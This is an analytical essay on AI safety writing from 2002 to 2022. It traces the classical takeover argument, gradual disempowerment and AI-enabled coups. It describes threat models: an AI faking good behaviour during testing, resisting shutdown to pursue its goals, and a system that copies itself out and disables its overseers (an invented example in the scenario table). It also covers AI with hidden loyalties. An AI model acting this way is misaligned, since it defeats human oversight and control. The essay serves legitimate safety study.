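# Gradual disempowerment and concentration of power in AI safety writing before 2023

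## AI takeover as the standard picture before 2023

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize control from humans. For roughly two decades, this was the usual picture of catastrophe in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing great harm. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, describes the work of 2000 to 2014 as mainly about how hard it is to give a superintelligent machine the right goals and predict its behaviour.

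Gradual disempowerment and power concentration both gained prominence in 2025 as worries distinct from AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a coordinated grab for power by AI. Power concentration is a small group of people using AI to gain extreme and lasting control over everyone else. Neither requires AI to revolt, and related ideas appear in texts written between 2002 and 2022. To judge whether the attention in 2025 revived long-marginal ideas or raised something new, we first have to look at AI takeover, the standard picture before 2023.

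### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as a risk that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The second half of the definition matters most here. Bostrom's 2002 list of scenarios already allowed for futures in which human life goes on under permanent constraint, and for a slow, irrevocable drift away from everything people value.

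Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised the classes to human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes near the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. In flawed realization, humanity reaches that level, but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the value it could have achieved. Subsequent ruination is a good start followed by permanent ruin. Bostrom remarked that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction.

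He ranks the other classes beside extinction because of a calculation about future lives. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point then saves, in expectation, 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives. Nearly all of the loss lies in the future, so a civilisation that survives but squanders its future loses almost as much as one that dies. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that it doesn't matter when they are lived, which many philosophers would dispute. An extinction-only definition also faces a simpler objection. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe runs down, so the catastrophe can be at most premature extinction,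 not extinction as such.

Outcomes without a takeover therefore counted from the start. The wiki entry *Existential risk* on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, gives "permanent global totalitarianism" as one of its two examples, next to extinction. But the definition sets conditions that bear on both of the 2025 worries. A tyranny has to last to count as an existential catastrophe. In 2002 Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that endures for a decade as horrible but endurable, since humanity could recover. A loss of human control doesn't automatically count either, because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, whatever its species. Replacing people with machines would be a catastrophe if, for instance, the machines had no conscious experience, because nobody would be there to enjoy the civilisation's riches. Anyone who thinks people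 should keep running their own affairs, even if capable and happy machines would otherwise do so, has to add that as a separate premise. Bostrom himself says that calling a future flawed is a value judgment.

### The takeover argument in four steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom supplied most of the argument. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and wrote much of its early output. Bostrom gathered the existing ideas and added his own in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book brought the worry to a wide audience, and Burden and colleagues treat it as the culmination of the period.

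The first step is that AI comes to surpass humans. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a still better machine, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that intelligence confers power by comparing humans with other animals, and complained that the word makes readers think of a clever professor instead. Humans had no great advantage in claws or teeth, but they beat lions by inventing things like guns and money. On speed, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, expected that by the time someone wrote the decisive software, there might be more than enough hardware to run many fast copies, though they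 allowed that diminishing returns would slow the process. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, collected further doubts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's suggestion that exponentially growing complexity limits every kind of intelligence. They concluded that an explosion is neither inevitable nor impossible, which is about as much as reasoning can establish without evidence.

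The next claim is that the AI's goals may differ from human ones. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the underlying idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means only the ability to predict, plan and find means to an end. Critics such as the writer Michael Chorost and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger object that a superintelligent machine would understand morality better than people do and would act on it. Bostrom's answer is that even if there are moral facts that move every fully rational being, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty grasps those facts. This answer works, but it shows only that such a machine is possible. The economist Caplan (2016), in an exchange with Yudkowsky, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically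 nice", which one can accept without expecting them to be dangerous.

Proponents argue that an AI's goals probably will differ from ours, and not just that they could, because it is hard to state exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, without considering that this would include his food. Vold and Harris repeat a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and collect it again, indefinitely. They are unsure whether we can learn much from such cases about far more capable systems.

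The third step, on which the word "takeover" depends, is that acquiring power helps achieve most goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. A system whose sole goal is to calculate the digits of pi has a use for more computers and a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. Even a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever to keep checking that it had made 32. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the "robot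 rebellion" as science fiction. They thought an AI could endanger people without hating them, because people live on energy and materials for which it may find other uses. They added that an unsafe system might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop, in which case good behaviour during testing would prove little.

Bostrom qualified this step. His clearest cases concern a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which here means one superintelligent agent without serious rivals. He wrote that when several agents of similar strength compete, strategic considerations complicate their reasons for acquiring resources in ways not yet fully understood. The argument is therefore strongest for a lone superintelligence and least clear for a world of many AI systems, firms and states.

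This is why the fourth step, that the AI gains a decisive advantage, matters so much. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom meant an advantage large enough for complete world domination; Vold and Harris use the phrase more loosely, for performance well above the human level in some relevant domain. The standard illustration is that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson long disputed whether one project could pull so far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a sudden local leap likely, while Hanson expected gains to spread through a wider economy. If Hanson was right, the lone superintelligence of the third step would never appear. The institute later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

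Vold and Harris also wrote the argument out as numbered premises, which they say earlier proponents had rarely if ever done. Their premises imply that it is *possible* to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence, but they put the probability very low and found few convincing examples in the literature. That seems fair to the classical form of the argument, though they report that by 2019 writers such as Eric Drexler and Stuart Russell had dropped the intelligence explosion and argued that people could lose control of less advanced machines. More important for the comparison with 2025, all four steps of the argument concern the abilities and goals of an AI system, and human institutions hardly appear except as something the machine overcomes.

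### Alignment, and with whom

The natural remedy was to work on the second step and build AI whose goals do not diverge. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) gave this aim its most influential narrow definition: an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This property, later called intent alignment, concerns motive, not competence. An assistant who buys apples because he sincerely believes his employer likes them is aligned, even if the employer actually prefers oranges. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on the problem, called the definition "extremely imprecise", since neither "trying" nor "what the operator wants" has a clear meaning for a machine.

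The operator in that definition can be anyone. An AI that faithfully helps a would-be dictator is intent-aligned, and so is each of a thousand AI systems that help a thousand firms drive one another out of business. This is consistent with Christiano's view, since he presented alignment as one problem among several. But the field's casual wording often obscured whose wishes an aligned AI would serve. When Christiano explained the term on the podcast AXRP in 2021, he said a system is aligned if it tries to do what "we" want, without specifying an operator. Yudkowsky had addressed the question in the early 2000s by proposing that AI should carry out what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster, insofar as their wishes agree. Burden and colleagues note that he left open how much agreement this would take.

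### Where the writing appeared

When Yudkowsky drafted his chapter, he found no major works on AI as a global risk to cite. The literature that followed came from a few places. His own Singularity Institute first hoped to build a safe superintelligence, later turned to the safety problem itself, and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including AI. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, carried essays and long comment threads, and the Alignment Forum grew out of it as a place for more technical posts. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the Oxford institute and dealt with states, firms and international politics, so worries about human power were more likely to be discussed there.

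These circles overlapped heavily. Yudkowsky's chapter appeared in a volume that Bostrom co-edited, and Hanson was an associate of Bostrom's institute. Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis for a philosophy journal in *General purpose intelligence*, and posted the paper on LessWrong for criticism before the journal printed it. Blog posts served many of the purposes that journal articles serve in other fields, so a search for early statements would miss a good deal if it left them out.

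### Three questions for every scenario

Later scenarios differ from the classical takeover in who ends up with power, whether any person intended the outcome, and how fast it happens. A takeover counts as unintended here, even if the AI system follows a plan, because its makers did not want the result. The examples in the table are invented.

| Who ends up with power | Did people intend it? | How fast? | Example |
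|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system | No | Days or months | A research system copies itself to outside data centres and disables everyone who could shut it down. |
| Many AI systems, none dominant | No | Decades | Firms hand lending, hiring and management to AI because their rivals do, until no board can take the decisions back. |
| Nobody | No | Hours | The automated defences of two states react to each other and start a war before any official can step in. |
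| A small group | Yes | Days | A general with an army of drones takes the capital without asking a single soldier to obey. |
| A small group | Yes | Years | A ruling party uses automated surveillance to isolate each opponent before he finds allies. |
| A small group | No | Years | One firm's lead in AI compounds until its owners hold most of the world's wealth, though none of them set out to rule. |

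The first row is the standard picture. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the second row, and the fourth covers an AI-enabled coup, which is an illegitimate seizure of the state that relies on AI instead of human supporters. The other rows matter because earlier writers often described scenarios that differ from a 2025 scenario in only one column.

Resemblance alone is a poor test of whether an earlier text is a precursor to a 2025 argument. A text counts as a precursor if it contains at least one essential premise of the argument, whether or not the later authors drew on it. For example, a passage explaining why a ruler with capable machines could do without the loyalty of soldiers qualifies, but the word "totalitarianism" in a list of possible catastrophes does not, because it gives no reason why AI should bring totalitarianism about.

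## What the 2025 papers on disempowerment and AI-enabled coups claim

The worry about a slow loss of human influence got its present name in January 2025 from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argued that even steady improvements in AI, with no sudden jump in ability, could end in an existential catastrophe. An 11-page version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), followed in July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. In April, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar addressed the other worry, concentration of power, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI.

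### Gradual disempowerment in six premises

Kulveit and colleagues, who list forerunners going back to Bostrom's 2002 paper, number six core claims. Regrouping their argument slightly makes it easier to check older texts for each part of it:

D1. AI becomes a competitive substitute for people in almost all social functions, from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship.

D2. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people's labour, taxes and consent.

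D3. Competition pushes firms, states and individuals to replace people with AI, so no AI has to scheme against anyone.

D4. Failures in the economy, in culture and in the state make one another worse.

D5. The loss of human influence becomes irreversible.

D6. Making each AI system do what its operator wants is not enough to prevent this.

The argument depends mostly on D2. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly than Christiano did, to mean how well any system, whether a machine or an institution, satisfies what people want. People keep institutions aligned explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. But institutions also depend on people, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, skilled and willing. The paper treats this implicit pressure as more important than the explicit kind, and as easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society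 without it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses coffee as an everyday example. A customer in a rich country can count on finding coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas all work for their own gain, and because the customer has money, which mostly comes from work too. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work, people by default stop receiving wages, and their purchases no longer determine what the economy produces. These figures show how much the economy depends on people today. The claim that this dependence is why the economy serves people as well as it does is causal and needs other evidence.

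D1 distinguishes AI from earlier technology. Looms and calculators took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI might take over the complex work as well. As for D3, a firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. AI labour is also easy to copy, and employers pay no minimum wage or social contributions for it. Students have less reason to train for an occupation they expect to be automated, and the resulting shortage of skilled people speeds up automation. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, good wages would not show that workers are safe.

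The paper's argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so a creed that ruined its communities tended to disappear with them. This roughly limited the harm any ideology could do. Once AI systems write, spread and even consume much of a culture, a harmful ideology could outlast its human followers. The paper's main real-world example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their texts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm was small. The episode caused no loss of control, but it is decent evidence that machines can help a cultural pattern survive.

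### The rentier state, step by step

The best historical support for D2 comes from political science work on rentier states, which get most of their income from outside sources, such as oil revenue, instead of from taxes on their citizens.

A state that has no such income needs people to work in its economy and administration, pay taxes and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this need drove rulers to make concessions. An advanced economy required educated workers and a mass army required motivated recruits, so governments had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocrats who invested in education helped prepare a transition to democracy two generations later.

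A government funded by oil depends less on how productive its people are. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the elites and the army loyal. The state becomes more independent of the population without repealing any rights.

If AI systems produce most of the wealth, the government can fund itself by taxing AI profits, much as an oil state lives off oil revenue. It then has less reason to educate people or keep them content, and it loses less if it takes their rights away. An oil state still needs human police, soldiers and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order, but AI could do those jobs as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might continue while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, and even on what the existing law is.

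The analogy supports a tendency, and Norway is one exception. It had settled democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has kept them. The state of a country's institutions when the money arrives therefore probably matters a good deal, which is encouraging for present-day democracies. But Norway has always needed its citizens' work, so it is weak evidence about a state that needs neither their work nor their taxes.

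### How the losses spread, and whether they last

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can spread harmful influence to one another as well as keep one another in check. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the paper also cites the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. The paper's more original point is that a remedy in one of these systems can shift the burden to another. If wages vanish and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, this may solve poverty, but citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI-made culture gains great power over what they read and hear.

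How bad the outcome would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. In the relative case, people may grow richer while they control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they can't reliably get food or shelter, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative case as an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. That judgement is the extra value premise that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe leaves open. A reader who would be satisfied with a rich and well-treated humanity among more powerful machines can accept D1 to D5 and still see no catastrophe in the relative case.

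Such a reader does have to explain what would keep people rich and well treated. People might live off their property, as pensioners do. The paper cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example seems to me to fit only half of the argument, because the aristocrats lost their dominance but did not go hungry. To get from relative to absolute disempowerment, we have to assume that owners with no other form of power eventually lose the protection of the law as well.

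The argument for D5, the claim of irreversibility, is that AI would remove a check on bad regimes. Past regimes, even monstrous ones, ran on human labour and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. A society that runs on AI would have no such automatic correction, and a government with advanced surveillance might stop a revolt before it begins. This is plausible if AI has replaced people almost everywhere, but while the replacement is only half complete, people can still withhold work and refuse orders. D5 therefore depends on a nearly complete version of D1, much stronger than the early stages of the story require. Kulveit and colleagues call the overall risk substantial but give no numerical estimate.

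### Would aligned AI be enough?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that truly aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment. Suppose everyone had an assistant that was as capable as any company's AI and really tried to do what its user wanted. Long before people lost control of the treasury or the police, these assistants would have given them excellent advice on how to keep it and helped them reach agreements with one another. If people gradually lost power anyway, one would suspect that the assistants had not been aligned.

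Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment can continue even while every AI system follows its local instructions. A company's AI that removes the last human managers to save money is doing what the company asked. Good advice doesn't remove the competitive pressure either, because a firm or country that heeds a warning can still lose ground to one that ignores it. They also doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour, given its likely speed, scale and complexity. Yet one remedy they propose is AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and remain competitive, which nearly concedes that such assistants would help.

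Much of the disagreement depends on who operates the AI systems. If the strongest systems serve companies and governments, they can disempower everybody else without any failure of alignment, and the objection fails. If everyone has an equally strong assistant from the start, the objection is strong, but it assumes an even spread of power that may not exist. I think D6 holds for alignment in the narrow sense. Alignment together with wide access and some way of making binding agreements could well be enough, but AI developers can't supply all of that alone.

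### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different, sociological criticism of both the paper and a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both include only positive feedback, in which each change strengthens the next, and leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes forces that slow or reverse it. In these accounts, job losses lead to further losses of influence, but never to a mass movement that wins an election. He calls them technologically deterministic because they treat society as passively receiving technology as it advances.

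Jedlička can point to many examples of workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled, and so perhaps better able to organise. He also expects countries to take different paths, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, and this makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

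Jedlička also argues that expectations can change what happens. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to transform everything may act early enough to alter the outcome. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expected arrival of a technological threshold, possibly before the threshold itself. People who hear a forecast that they will be disempowered could therefore act to prevent it.

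He is right that the original paper gives little attention to organised conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they propose regulation, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic processes. But they treat resistance mainly as something competition or surveillance will overcome, and say little about how it might succeed.

But the historical cases help Jedlička less than they seem to. He notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI would remove that need. If D2 is true, resistance becomes weaker the longer people wait. Variety among countries doesn't guarantee safety either, because Kulveit and colleagues warn that the strongest economies may end up being those whose populations have given up the most control. The criticism does undermine any impression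 that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable. Jedlička doesn't claim more than that, and grants that some paths may still lead to it.

### AI-enabled coups in six premises

Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned that power slips away from people altogether. In a coup, a few people end up with it. The argument of Forethought can be put as follows:

C1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power has needed many other people to cooperate, and this need spreads power through society.

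C2. Sufficiently advanced AI can do the work of those people, so the need disappears.

C3. Leaders could obtain AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.

C4. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that others fail to detect.

C5. A few people could gain exclusive access to much stronger AI than everyone else has.

C6. Those who seize power in this way could keep it indefinitely.

C1 has the most history behind it. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Someone with an obedient machine workforce would not have to persuade anyone and could withstand a general strike. C2 requires AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills relevant to seizing power, and robots that can replace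 soldiers. Forethought described this as far beyond the systems of April 2025, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

C3, C4 and C5 describe different dangers, and a coup might involve only one of them. Open loyalty to a leader can arise from a decision that looks ordinary. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military AI obey the commander sounds reasonable. This becomes a problem when an order conflicts with the law and the designers haven't settled which should prevail. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and it expects pressure to make systems respect the law. It fears that a war or another emergency would cut short the scrutiny of these systems.

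Like a human spy, an AI with a secret loyalty would appear to work for an institution while actually serving someone else. The risk grows if AI comes to do most AI research, because few humans would be left to notice. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims in experiments, though in a 2025 report Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover. The report says it is unclear whether detection will keep pace with concealment.

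Exclusive access could arise in two ways. Rising costs, government centralisation or a runaway lead in research might leave only one or two developers at the frontier. Within each, security rules might then shut out ordinary staff while a few executives or officials kept full access. I think this premise deserves the most attention, because exclusive access also makes the other dangers worse. If many independent groups have comparable AI, they can inspect one another's systems and resist a coup. But a single group that is far ahead might be the only one competent to check its own systems.

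A coup doesn't require C6, but an existential catastrophe does, because Bostrom counted a tyranny from which humanity recovers as endurable. Forethought argues that a ruler could eventually replace even close allies with AI, removing the people best placed to turn on him, and could leave AI systems to pursue his goals far into the future. If the coup happened in the leading AI country, its rulers might come to dominate the rest of the world.

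Progress on alignment doesn't remove this risk, since an intent-aligned AI would also serve a would-be dictator. If alignment fails without anyone noticing, he may seize power with the help of systems that only pretend to be loyal and later lose it to them, which would make the coup the first stage of a classical AI takeover.

Forethought is much more hopeful about remedies than Kulveit and colleagues, who say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. To prevent coups, it recommends rules that forbid AI systems to assist them, independent audits for secret loyalties, several suppliers of military AI, and access to advanced systems for many separate parties. It believes these measures could make the risk very low. There is some reason for this optimism, since almost everyone has an interest in preventing a coup, whereas each company gains from replacing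 its own workers. But Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might dismantle the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It also advises against a single centralised AI project unless other risks make one necessary, even though such a project might race less and guard its technology better.

The two arguments overlap in D2 and C1, which both treat the need for human cooperation as a restraint on power. In the gradual case the restraint weakens because many people make sensible local decisions, while in a coup somebody exploits its absence. Gradual disempowerment could also make a coup easier. For example, a government that had automated its police merely to save money, and that no longer relied on its citizens' taxes, would be easier for a small group to seize. An older text about soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can therefore be relevant to both arguments, while one about companies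 that automate to survive is relevant mainly to gradual disempowerment.

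## Competition that erodes human values, 2002–2016

The idea that competition can make people lose something no competitor wants to destroy goes back to the 2002 paper in which Bostrom introduced existential risk. He sorted catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises but changes gradually and irrevocably until the things people value have vanished or survive only in traces. Bostrom attributed this change to selection. If giving up something valuable provides an edge, those who give it up slowly crowd out those who keep it. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, later called this process value erosion.

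Bostrom thought the scenario had a significant probability. Although it might take a very long time to play out, he called it a weighty concern for long-term strategy because choices made soon could put civilisation on a course it can't leave. Once rapid evolution or a race to colonise space has begun, it may be impossible to stop, so the only workable remedy may be to prevent it from starting. He thought the other whimper on his list, conquest by extraterrestrials, could be left to future generations.

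### Why selection might turn against what people value

The 2002 paper only outlined the argument, in an appendix that Bostrom described as a suggestive narrative. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), which had circulated in draft since May 2001, gave the full version. Bostrom began by disputing what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will go on improving things because it has led from primitive life to minds and cultures. He argued that this past success may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers would still be on one of the exceptions, looking back on a long record of progress. He also argued that even if the progress was inevitable, it could end.

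He then argued that present-day comfort depends on a mismatch between human desires and reproductive success. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly anyone does. Average income has risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. This contradicts Thomas Malthus, who expected people to have more children as their income rose, until wages fell back. But population growth has been slow only because people want few children and a child takes about 15 years to mature.

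Digital minds would have no such limits. Bostrom was thinking mainly of uploads, or emulations, which are made by scanning a brain in fine detail and rebuilding its workings in software. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult from the start, so the population might double within days, faster than any economy could grow. Settling space wouldn't help for long, because the resources within reach would grow only roughly with the square of time, while the population grew exponentially. Unless somebody restricted copying, average income would fall towards subsistence, and any trait that cost more than it earned would become a handicap.

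Competition might favor traits other than the ones we care about. In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads become "mindless outsourcers". An upload stops doing arithmetic because a specialist supplier does it more cheaply, then buys in its language skills, and finally hires software to run its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and lose business to the rest. If standard components turn out to be more efficient than whole minds, the economy could end up full of sophisticated machinery but without any conscious beings. For Bostrom, the catastrophe would be the absence of conscious beings rather than the replacement of biological humans.

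In the other scenario, which he called "all-work-and-no-fun", the workers stay conscious but their lives consist of monotonous labour. Humour, friendship, art and sport have disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete. This scenario is easier to accept because it doesn't require a theory of which systems are conscious. The outsourcing scenario also depends on a guess that mental components can work well without being tailored to one another. Bostrom conceded that this might be wrong, in which case something like a whole human mind could remain the most efficient unit.

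Play and poetry might survive as ways to advertise ability. A peacock's tail is useful because only a healthy bird can grow one, and dancing well or writing verse may work in the same way. Bostrom gave three reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but an upload can reproduce alone. Auditors who inspect a mind directly could make display unnecessary, much as lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches. The displays that remain might also be worthless in themselves, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest publicly destroyed their wealth.

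Bostrom wrote that we have no strong reason to assume that selection will favour bleak traits, or to assume the opposite. His argument is conditional, but it has force because, if selection does favour such traits, it takes little for a valued way of life to lose nearly everything.

### How a small sacrifice compounds

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn a 5% return each period. The first reinvests everything. The second spends a fifth of its gains on things it values, such as music and time with friends, and grows by 4%. After *n* periods, the first group is (1.05/1.04)ⁿ times as rich as the second. The first group's share of their combined wealth is about 72% after 100 periods, 91% after 240 and 99% after 480.

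The second group has had its music all along, and its wealth has grown by a factor of about 150 million. It has been "outcompeted" only in the first of two senses that Bostrom distinguished in 2002. A way of life can hold a shrinking share of all resources, or it can lose what it has until it dies out. Kulveit and colleagues made the same distinction in 2025 between relative and absolute disempowerment.

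Which of the two happens depends largely on property rights. If the law protects everyone's possessions almost perfectly, the slower group loses only its share of the total. Otherwise its richer rivals may also take what it owns. In 2002 Bostrom left open whether a relative loss alone would count as a whimper. By 2004 he called it a disaster, because the faster group would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. That conclusion depends on the same extra value premise as the case against relative disempowerment.

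The example also assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts for 480 periods, with no tax, change of habits or slowdown that affects the leader first. Countries today differ widely in how much they spend on leisure and welfare, and the generous ones have not disappeared. But a few decades of human economic growth are a short test, and Bostrom expected uploads to go through the equivalent of many generations very quickly.

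### A single authority as the remedy

Bostrom rejected the idea of preventing ruthless competitors from arising. Copying errors are easy to stop in digital minds, but learning, self-improvement and new combinations of skills could also produce such competitors. A society that banned all of these would stagnate. Besides, some people alive today would surely copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply.

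Bostrom preferred to change economic incentives. A government could tax outsourcing to mindless components and subsidise minds that remain whole, while still letting the economy use such components where they were most productive. But a country with this policy would grow more slowly than its rivals and, anticipating this, might even abandon the policy before it lost any ground. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no outside competitors. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code. It could leave most of life alone as long as it kept the power to intervene.

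Bostrom admitted that creating a singleton might raise the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime, which his 2002 paper had already listed as a separate danger. The two worries of 2025 therefore lead to conflicting advice here. Forethought advises against centralising AI development, but in the evolutionary argument the problem comes from rivalry between independent powers. Bostrom also mentioned a route that doesn't begin with central power. Advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, and those who still valued leisure could bargain for protection by joining the winning side. But he expected such an alliance to become a singleton in effect, after a damaging and risky struggle.

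### From digital minds to automated companies

Later writers took up the argument mainly in blog posts. Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), explained it with a laboratory experiment. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to replicate, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The strands no longer had to make protein coats or do anything else but replicate, so shorter strands that replicated faster took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

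Sotala thought human nature was similarly held in place by constraints that technology will remove. People can't yet merge their minds, rewrite their desires or copy their best workers, so nobody gains an advantage by doing so. He doubted that a singleton would solve the problem and expected humanity to vanish eventually, possibly within his lifetime. Spiegelman's experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It shows that replicators shed functions they no longer need, but the experimenter supplied everything the RNA needed, while a competitor in an economy has to keep producing something other people or machines want. The experiment doesn't show whether curiosity or affection helps with that.

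Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence*, where he called a society of technological marvels without conscious beings "a Disneyland with no children". The passage comes from a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which many AI systems, firms or states hold power and none dominates. Raemon (2022) used it outside that context, as the epigraph for *Takeoff & Takeover*, a collection of Alignment Forum posts on AI timelines and takeover.

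The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander picked up the passage in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). He was sure that harsh competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, would strip away love, art and family, since none of them is the most productive use of time. Later that month, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he extended the idea to human affairs in general. Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for what he called multipolar traps, in which competitors sacrifice some other value to do better in a contest and those who refuse fall behind. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, but all are worse off. In an arms race, for example, two countries that both double their armies are no safer and have less money for everything else.

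Alexander doubted that an authoritarian society could escape the trap, because it would have to compete with unconstrained foreign rivals. He hoped for a "Gardener", an entity that optimises for human values, which is close to Bostrom's singleton. The essay drew attention inside the field, and *Moloch*, a post from Bostrom's institute, suggested that researchers there might work on the idea.

Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) came closest to the arguments of 2025. Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customer is a mother who drives her child to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with machines, and each replacement raises profits. An automated fund then buys the shares. Finally, the batteries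 go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Such an economy could keep growing for centuries without any stage of it serving anyone's purposes.

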